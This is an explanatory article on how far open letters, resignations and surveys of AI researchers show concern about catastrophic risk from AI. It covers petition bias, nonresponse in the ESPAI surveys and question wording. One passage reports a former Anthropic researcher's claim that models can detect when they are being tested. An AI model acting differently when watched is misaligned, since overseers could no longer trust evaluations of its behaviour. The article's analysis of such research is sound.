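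None of these percentages measures how many staff agreed with the letter. Anthropic's 10% could mean that only a tenth of its staff agreed, or that everyone agreed and nine in ten never got round to signing. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, speaking of "such strong consensus" when asked about the letter. It is notable that the signers come from bitter rivals, but about 95% of staff did not sign, so the letter can neither establish nor refute a consensus among them.

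### Petitions about climate and evolution

Long lists of scientists have misled people before. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine began circulating a petition stating that there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. More than 31,000 Americans signed it, and opponents of climate policy still cite the number. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject, including engineers and doctors, could sign. Millions of Americans have such a degree, so the signers are well under 1% of those eligible, and the organisers themselves count only 39 climatologists among them.

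In 2001, *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 from the 1,400 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of those was an active climate researcher. Six said they would no longer sign it, three didn't remember it, one had died and five did not reply.

A survey gave a much better idea of what specialists thought. In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked earth scientists whether human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures. Of the 77 who specialised in climate and mostly published on it, 75 said yes. The petition could therefore collect 31,000 signatures even though nearly all of the people who knew most took the other side.

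In 2003 the National Center for Science Education parodied this kind of list. The Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, had been collecting the names of scientists who doubted Darwinian evolution. The centre responded with Project Steve, a statement supporting evolution that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie, could sign. It launched with 220 signatures. About 1% of Americans have such a name, which suggests that about 22,000 scientists would have signed if they could. Readers can scale up a petition's result in this way when signing is restricted to a group of known size, chosen for a reason unrelated to the opinion. The estimate is only a minimum, since many Steves who accept evolution never signed.

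Unlike the signers of the Oregon Petition, those of the AI letters include some of the most cited researchers in the field, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But the number of signatures is no more informative than it was for the Oregon Petition.

### Why people who agree may not sign

Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement, because most believers don't sign either. In the table above, believers always make up at least 26% of the people who didn't sign, compared with 30% of the whole field.

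Fear makes a signature even weaker evidence of what the signer believes. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when people misrepresent what they want because of perceived social pressure. He had earlier used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

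His argument is that people have different thresholds for the number of others who must sign before they will. Suppose ten researchers all privately agree with a letter. One will sign alone, two need to see two names first, and the others need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. Only the first signs, and the letter looks like a fringe view. If one of the two who needed two names becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she signs too. That makes two names, enough for the other to sign, and each new signature then meets the next person's threshold until nine have signed. Nobody's opinion of the letter has changed. A sudden rush of signatures, like the one in the spring of 2023, may therefore come from people who had agreed for years.

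Hendrycks said in November 2026 that some groups privately agreed with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic unsafe, but were afraid to sign. This is plausible, since Anthropic is rich and well connected, but any petition's organiser would like people to believe it, and outsiders can't check a claim about unnamed groups. None of the signers named on the statement's page lists Anthropic as a current employer. Readers can infer almost nothing from this, because Anthropic's staff might not have signed whether they rejected the accusation or many accepted it and wanted to keep their jobs.

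Social pressure can also lead people to sign. At a company whose chief executive has signed, a sceptic might sign to avoid looking careless. In both situations, an anonymous survey of the same staff would be a better guide to what they believe.

### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

When the signers run AI companies, many critics suspect a commercial motive. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in Undark in 2023 that talking about a hypothetical extinction costs a company less than fixing the bias, surveillance and job losses that its products already cause. He also argued that "doomsaying is great marketing," because a technology that could end the world sounds worth buying. Still, he knew many of the signers and thought most were genuinely worried.

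Critics had more grounds for suspicion by September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning of danger just as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk drew attention away from harms such as AI in warfare, where "these systems are already used to kill people". Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

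The companies replied that their actions supported their words. Anthropic said it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *A Non-Cynical Reading of AI Risk Letters*, written after the 2023 statement, offered an older reply. It questioned why Sam Altman would hold no equity in OpenAI if he only wanted to get richer, and why academics would sign. It concluded that the leaders believed what they preached with "quasi-religious conviction" but still misled the public.

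Warnings can cost the companies money. Martin noted in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026. Altman had by then postponed OpenAI's share sale because of safety concerns, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Falling stocks and a delayed sale are hard to see as signs of successful advertising.

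Anthropic's prospectus also fits poorly with the marketing theory. If fear sold shares, a prospectus, which is written to sell them, should emphasize the danger. Anthropic's does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The warning isn't strong evidence of sincerity either, because companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

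Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so two months of alarming headlines did not scare investors away. OpenAI may also have had ordinary financial reasons to wait.

This evidence counts against the crudest version of the charge, in which executives invent a danger to raise their share price. It does not refute Calo's version, because sincere executives can still emphasize the dangers that make their products look impressive and ask for the rules that suit them. An executive's signature is weaker evidence of belief than one from somebody with nothing to sell, because an executive who privately doubted the danger would also have reasons to sign.

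### Resignations and forfeited shares

Critics who discount signatures often take resignations more seriously. Three well-known departures differ a good deal in what they cost.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, after a decade there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company, and added that Google had acted responsibly. He was wealthy, famous and near retirement, so he gave up relatively little. His departure matters more for removing a conflict of interest from his later statements.

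Daniel Kokotajlo took a much larger risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he put his shares at about 85% of his family's net worth. After Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox that May, OpenAI dropped the threat and he kept the shares. Keeping them doesn't weaken the evidence of his concern, because he expected to lose them when he refused. Someone who secretly thought OpenAI was in safe hands would have had little reason to give up so much for the right to criticise it.

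Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and posted that the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months and that staff had to stay for six before receiving any shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he might have profited if such warnings raised the value of AI companies, or lost money if they lowered it.

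Coxon also gained an audience, as his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Some people would give up a good deal of money for that. On balance, his resignation is still better evidence of sincerity than a signature, because he gave up a job that few people would leave lightly.

Resignations reveal much less about how many colleagues agree. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed. A researcher who fears AI may well think they can best make it safer from inside the company, so most people who share that fear might never resign. On the other hand, Anthropic has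 more than 5,000 employees, so even if only one in a thousand shared Coxon's fears, about five people might resign and make headlines.

People who make sacrifices for a belief can still be wrong. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops unharvested because they expected the world to end that October. Their sacrifice proved only that they were sincere. Insiders know some things that outsiders don't, and Coxon's report that models can detect when researchers are testing them deserves weight because he worked with the models. But he also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later, and people outside the company can judge that argument for themselves.

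### What a list of names can prove

Before 2023, people could dismiss extinction from AI as something no serious scientist worried about. Hendrycks told The New York Times that even people in AI commonly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". Several hundred confirmed names, with job titles, made that much harder to maintain. An anonymous survey can estimate how common a view is, but it doesn't provide names of people a journalist or senator could call.

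Statements also create common knowledge, which was CAIS's stated aim in 2023. Suppose two researchers at rival companies privately favour a slowdown, but each would support it publicly only if sure that the other would too. Each may even suspect that the other agrees, but neither acts while unsure of what the other expects. A public list with both names removes most of that doubt. The February letter to Google and OpenAI made the same point about the Pentagon's pressure on the companies: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," as Axios quoted it.

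John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Six weeks later Amodei published his call to slow down, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin. The letter may have made that easier, since senior people at three of the four companies had already signed it. The hacking incidents of that summer and Coxon's resignation probably mattered at least as much.

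## What do surveys of AI researchers find, and who answers them?

Unlike the open letters, surveys can estimate what share of AI researchers worry about catastrophe. In the longest-running series, the typical respondent has expected advanced AI to do more good than harm, but has also put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%. Most of the researchers invited did not answer, so the results could be misleading if their views differ from those of the researchers who did.

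### The surveys since 2012

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, drawn from two groups of conferences, a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Some of the conferences were about building general AI, so their participants had already shown an interest in the subject. The 170 people who answered gave an average chance of 18% that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe. Among the most cited authors, the average was 8%.

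The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2016 edition went to everyone who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that beats humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median (middle) answer for the worst outcome was 5%, as it was again in 2022 and 2023. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to researchers who had published at the same two conferences and got a median of 2%.

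For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. The paper also summarises a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) about research priorities. The newest of these surveys is a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see how the group answered and can then revise their answers. Its organisers questioned 272 people, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026).

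| Survey | People invited | Answers (share of those invited) | Main result on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four lists, including the 100 most cited authors | 170 (31%) | Mean of 18% for an existential catastrophe |
| ESPAI 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 (21%) | Median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 (20%) | Median of 2% for the same |
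| ESPAI 2022 | Half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | Median of 5%, mean of 14% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | Median of 5%, mean of 9% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers in an online archive | 4,260 (4%) | 3% most worried about existential risk |
| AAAI survey, 2025 | AAAI members | 475 (share unknown) | 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing general AI directly |
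| Delphi study, 2026 | Specialists in AI risk | 272 (share unknown) | 5 of 24 risks over 10% likely to cause catastrophe |

Part of the gap between Müller and Bostrom's 18% and ESPAI's 5% arises because the first is a mean and the second a median. A few people who answer 80% or 90% can raise a mean a long way without moving the median, so it is fairer to compare the 18% with ESPAI's means of 14% and 9%. It is harder to explain why the median was 2% in 2019 but 5% in the surveys before and after it, since two careful teams questioned the same population.

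How worried researchers appear also depends on what a survey asks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on ESPAI 2022 and 2023, describes two other surveys from those years. In one, 36% of 327 researchers on language technology agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In the other, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. A researcher could easily consider such a catastrophe plausible and still be optimistic.

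All of these figures are becoming outdated. Grace wrote in 2025 that the results of ESPAI 2024 were "coming soon!", but papers from March 2026 still used the 2023 survey for comparison. Respondents to the 2023 survey answered in October of that year, before most of the AI systems now in use existed.

The November 2026 survey that Sandle reported, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, is hard to interpret because the article's summary doesn't give the survey's name, the number of respondents or the list they came from. If the sample resembled ESPAI's, opinion would have shifted a good deal since 2023, when only 35% of ESPAI respondents preferred slower progress over the next five years and 38% preferred faster. But the ESPAI question was which speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, not what governments or companies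 should do. The November figure could also have come from a survey of safety researchers, without any change in opinion.

### How the 2023 survey worked

People cite ESPAI 2023 more than any other survey of AI researchers, and its organisers published enough detail for others to test it.

Grace and her colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066, of which 1,607 didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded. Each invitation contained a private link, so enthusiasts couldn't circulate the survey as they could a petition.

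The team first offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another random 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. However, it included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier editions, so recipients who looked into these could have worked out that the survey would cover risk.

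Most questions went to a random part of the sample to keep the survey short. Everyone got the question about good and bad outcomes, and nearly everyone then got one of three questions about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% for two of the versions and 10% for the third, and between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, put the chance at 10% or more. Only 655 people answered the version about the next hundred years because the software gave the other 2,000 a different version. Critics have sometimes mistakenly assumed that those 2,000 skipped the question.

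In 2023, 68% of the same researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of eleven specific dangers, respondents were most concerned about false information such as deepfakes, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. Seven in ten wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

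AI researchers were less pessimistic after the open letters of 2023 than before them. In the summer of 2022, 48% of those surveyed put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. By October 2023, after ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement, 38% did. The second survey covered more conferences, but researchers who had published at the original two gave very similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the fall.

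### Could worried researchers have answered more often?

Only 15% of the invited researchers responded, so the survey alone isn't enough to infer much about the whole field. If, for example, 40% of respondents think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, they make up only 6% of the people invited (40% of 15%). The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the nonrespondents hold that view, to 91%, if all of them do.

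Nobody believes either extreme. A narrower range requires an assumption about how much more often people with the view answered. If s is their share among respondents, and they were r times as likely to answer as everyone else, then

true share = (s/r) / (s/r + 1 − s)

With s at 40%, this gives:

| How likely people with the view were to answer, compared with others | True share |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% |
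| Equally likely | 40% |
| One and a half times as likely | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |

Even with a threefold difference, nearly one in five researchers would hold the view. Like a petition, the survey also establishes a minimum number of concerned researchers, whatever the others think. About 1,000 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

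Differences in who responds could more easily change the well-known 5% median. Asked about good and bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. If those people were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up only half of the field, and any larger difference would put the field's median below 5%. Response rates of a little over 17% for those people and under 13% for the rest would be enough.

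A quarter of respondents gave low figures on the extinction questions, probably 1% or less. For the median of the whole field to be that low, researchers with higher estimates would have to have been three times as likely to answer as those with low ones. A true median of 2% or 3% is therefore quite possible, but one close to zero would require a very large difference in response rates.

### What the organisers checked

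Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that people strongly motivated by extinction risk can't have produced the 5% median. She offers several pieces of evidence, some much better than others.

In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and Grace calculates that the medians would stay at 5% even if everyone who quit was among the least concerned. So sceptics did not quit in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction. This argument would be weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. In either year, we can't learn anything from completion rates about people who ignored the invitation.

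To compare people who answered with people who didn't, the team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. The paper's abstract says that most groups "responded at similar rates", which understates these differences.

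The gaps in response had little effect on the median, because the groups mostly gave similar answers. Academics and people in industry both gave extinction a median chance of 5%. Among researchers with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. People who had studied in Asia gave a higher median for extinction, 10%, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer, so correcting for region would make the field look slightly more worried.

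This comparison can't detect bias within a group. If two professors have the same age, sex and number of citations, but only the one who worries about AI answers, the demographic check won't reveal the bias. The gaps it did find aren't reassuring either, because response rates that differ by a factor of 1.4 or more between groups are evidently common, and a gap of that size between the worried and the unworried would be enough to pull the median below 5%.

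Grace's best evidence comes from people who had thought little about the subject. The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who chose "very little" or "a little", which meant at most that it had come up in conversation a few times, still gave a median 5% chance of extinction, compared with 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. Someone who has barely thought about a topic is unlikely to have answered a survey to promote their view of it, and the $50 payment is a more plausible reason. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

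This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that a crowd of committed worriers created the result, but committed sceptics could still be missing from the sample. Grace knows of a few people who refused for reasons connected with their opinions, and a "tiny informal poll" suggested that such people might be 10% of those who didn't answer. If they are, if all of them would put the risk below 5%, and if the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share of the field giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53% and the median would not change. The median would start to drop if such refusers were 16% of those who didn't answer.

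A better test would be to pick a few hundred of the people who didn't answer, offer them far more than $50, and ask only the extinction question. If most of them replied and their median was also about 5%, the objection that nonrespondents hold different views would be much weaker.

### The argument with the critics

Some researchers object to the questions more than to the sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that many of ESPAI's questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day beat humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and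 later regretted it.

Dietterich is right that the question on good and bad outcomes includes an instruction to assume that such machines will exist. A person who thinks they are impossible could still answer 10%, and would then be counted among the worried in headlines. But the three extinction questions have no such instruction, and their medians were no lower. Grace also replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Van Erven's regret may matter more for later editions, because if sceptics who took part once refuse the next time, the series will gradually lose the people whose absence would most damage its results.

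O'Donovan and colleagues, who study science and technology at University College London, reject the practice of asking researchers for probabilities. They say it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They also point out that ESPAI comes from an organisation focused on existential risk.

For their own, larger survey, they listed 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted online between 2020 and early 2024, and invited a random 99,516 of them, without offering payment. The 3,718 answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" varied widely. The most common were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), while 3% named existential risk. The team's article for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, is subtitled "Our survey suggests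 not".

The question can't show that, because it measured only what people put first, like polls that ask voters for their top issue. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% in one survey and write "misinformation" in the other without contradicting herself. ESPAI's respondents also put false information at the top when they rated a list of dangers.

The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It made separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Its example for alignment and control is a worry about letting AI make "increasingly high-stakes decisions" without knowing whether it shares our interests. These categories and existential risk add up to as much as 12%, although some answers may be in more than one category. Worries of this kind would then be about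 as common as worries about malicious use, though most researchers would still have named something else.

Grace criticises O'Donovan's sample, saying that only 4% of the people invited ended up in the results, compared with 15% for ESPAI, and that the team doesn't seem to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or 4.3%, so Grace's figure is the one to compare with ESPAI's. In the analysed responses, 3% named existential risk, but the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%, depending on how the rest would have answered. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their sample probably has some self-selection bias.

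ESPAI has the better sample, but the London survey included a question that ESPAI didn't. Both found that most researchers are optimistic. Of O'Donovan's respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. The two teams disagree mainly about what to do with researchers' guesses. The London team values them as evidence of how the people closest to AI see it. Grace agrees that the numbers are rough, but argues that any AI policy is a bet on the future, and that guesses from thousands of informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

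### Samples of people who came for the subject

Some much higher figures come from people who attended an event because they cared about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard, taken before they heard the speakers. The median answer to a question adapted from ESPAI was in the 40% to 60% band. The mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who had answered the original question.

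The study gives several reasons for the gap. The audience had chosen to attend and came from a different population than ESPAI's respondents, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between. The question had also changed, with respondents now choosing from ranges instead of writing in a number, and it included a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". The gap therefore doesn't show that people at Harvard, or people in general, are ten times as worried as AI researchers.

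The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* is a similar case. It covers 59 people who attended a February 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and agreed to have their answers published. One reader commented that people who worry about AI's present harms usually call themselves ethicists and are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security".

These 59 people probably know the arguments about AI risk better than most of ESPAI's respondents. But their answers can't show how convincing the arguments are to people who study them, because those who find them unconvincing tend to work on something else. In 2023 about one in ten of ESPAI's respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A survey of only that tenth would produce a median of 25% or more through selection alone.

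The Delphi study of 272 experts falls somewhere between ESPAI and the summit. Its participants came from industry, academia, government and community groups, but the University of Queensland describes them as AI risk experts, so many presumably work on the problem because they think it is serious. They assessed 24 categories of risk and, for five of them, put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% even if people took practical precautions over the next five years, according to *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*. Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the study's leaders, said the nuclear and aviation industries would treat risks of that size as intolerable.

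A catastrophe in the Delphi study needn't mean extinction. MIT Sloan's examples include hacking, biological weapons and autonomous weapons, any of which could kill many people and still leave humanity in charge of its future. The study's 10% and ESPAI's 5% therefore measure different things. The study is more useful for comparing one risk with another, since the same people judged all 24.

### Who counts as an expert?

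Headlines about what "AI experts" think rarely specify their field of expertise. ESPAI surveys people who recently published at leading machine-learning venues. They know how AI systems work and how quickly the field has moved, but ESPAI cautions that they "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and they may have no special insight into how AI will change society. Only 8% had thought a great deal about when machines might outperform humans at everything.

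People who specialise in AI safety know the ways a system might escape control and the standard objections, which may be a reason to give their estimates more weight. But they are also the people most likely to have entered the field because they were already afraid. ESPAI's 9% median among those who had thought a lot about the subject has the same problem, since they may have thought about it because they were worried rather than the other way round.

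In a well-known example from philosophy, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009 and found that 72% of those who specialised in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with 15% of philosophers overall. It seems more likely that believers are drawn to the philosophy of religion than that the specialists had seen evidence the others had missed, but a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations. Following the same AI researchers for ten years would help, because it would show whether those who start out undecided become more or less worried as they learn.

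Social scientists can also claim relevant expertise, since much of the danger depends on what companies, armies and governments do with AI. O'Donovan and colleagues reached some of them because they drew on everyone who posts papers in the main AI categories, including researchers who study the technology's effects. They also cite an older finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step away. If that holds for AI, a confident estimate from a commentator deserves less weight than a hesitant one from somebody who trains the models.

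Yet few of the people who train the most powerful models appear in any of these surveys. Companies publish only part of their work, and ESPAI found people in industry less willing to answer. About three quarters of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. To reach insiders, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from the frontier companies and academia for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Such interviews can show what insiders have noticed and how they reason, but a hand-picked group of 25 can't show how common an opinion is.

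The right expert depends on the question. Machine-learning researchers are well placed to judge whether current methods will keep improving, while a biologist may know more about whether an AI could help someone start a pandemic. The chance of human extinction depends on both of these and on politics, so no one profession has all the relevant expertise. "AI experts put the risk of extinction at 5%" would be more accurate as "the median researcher who published at one of six AI venues in 2022, and who answered a survey, put it at 5%".

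## What does a stated 5% chance of extinction mean?

The four questions that Katja Grace and her colleagues used in the 2023 ESPAI all cover outcomes short of extinction as well as extinction itself. People usually quote ESPAI's 5% as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but the researchers never asked for exactly that.

One question was about long-run outcomes, and the worst of its five options was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other three were about extinction, and each respondent saw only one of them, picked at random. The broadest was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The last kept the broad wording but added "within the next 100 years".

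| What the question covered | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| The same, through failure to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |

The text of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives only a range, 41.2% to 51.4%, for the last column, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more on each of the three extinction questions. The 51.4% must belong to the question about control, because its median of 10% means that at least half of the group answered 10% or more. In one place the paper describes these respondents as giving "greater than 10%", which must be a slip, because the median would then be above 10%.

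Some of the 5% covers outcomes other than extinction. Grace writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that her team added "disempowerment" to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even though some people survive. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. "A 5% chance of extinction or something about as bad" would be a fairer summary.

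### A narrower question with a higher median

Human extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Someone who answered 10% to the control question and 5% to the broad one would be contradicting themselves, but no respondent saw both questions.

Luck in the random assignment probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two groups' answers. If the two wordings made no difference, groups this large would have means at least 3.2 points apart in fewer than one survey in a hundred. The much smaller groups in 2022 also had medians of 5% and 10%.

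The wording may have raised the answers. The phrase "human inability to control" AI begins to suggest how extinction could happen, and a specific story makes an outcome easier to imagine. In an experiment from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. A separate group judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its scenario was a special case of the first group's.

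A more charitable explanation is that some researchers read the control question as a conditional, and estimated how likely advanced AI would be to cause extinction if people couldn't control it. An answer of 10% or even 50% would then be consistent with a 5% risk overall.

The doubling of the median also overstates how much the answers differed. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. A difference of at most about ten people in a hundred was enough to double it.

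A more serious inconsistency is that the same people gave an average of nearly 17% across the three extinction questions but only 9% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, which ought to include extinction and other catastrophes. The question format may explain much of this gap. Unsure people tend to move towards an even split between the options, which is 20% each for five outcomes but 50% for a question with only "it happens" and "it doesn't".

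### Why the mean is three times the median

Ten imaginary researchers can reproduce most of the results for the broad extinction question. Suppose they answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, as in the survey, and four of the ten give at least 10%. The two highest answers account for about three-quarters of the mean. If the researcher who said 70% had said 10% instead, the mean would fall to 10.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

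The real answers were about as scattered. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%. The middle half spanned 19 points, probably from 1% to 20%. "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance" therefore wrongly implies that they agree. Many individuals are also torn, since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

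The median better shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who must act on the researchers' opinions and can't tell whose to trust, because it allows for the possibility that the pessimists are right, but a few people's answers can affect it a great deal. Reporting only the median can also hide a real change. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

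### Fives, tens and fifties

People asked for a probability mostly give round numbers. Somebody who writes 5% may have anything from 2% to 8% in mind, and 10% may just mean "a real possibility". ESPAI's median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but opinion could have drifted by a couple of points between surveys without changing the median, because 5% is such a popular answer.

An answer of 50% is harder to interpret. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in the 1990s that people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. Such an answer barely affects the median, but it adds as much to the mean as ten answers of 5%. If one ESPAI respondent in twenty wrote 50% for this reason, those answers would account for 2.5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean.

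### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked the public about extinction in two ways and got results that rounding can't explain. It had held a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 and wanted to compare the public's answers with its forecasters'. It recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online platform, and asked them for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, close to the 6% that specialists had given, the institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

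FRI then surveyed people from the same sample again, first showing them a list of ten events with their true probabilities. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million). This time, respondents had to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Difference |
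|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

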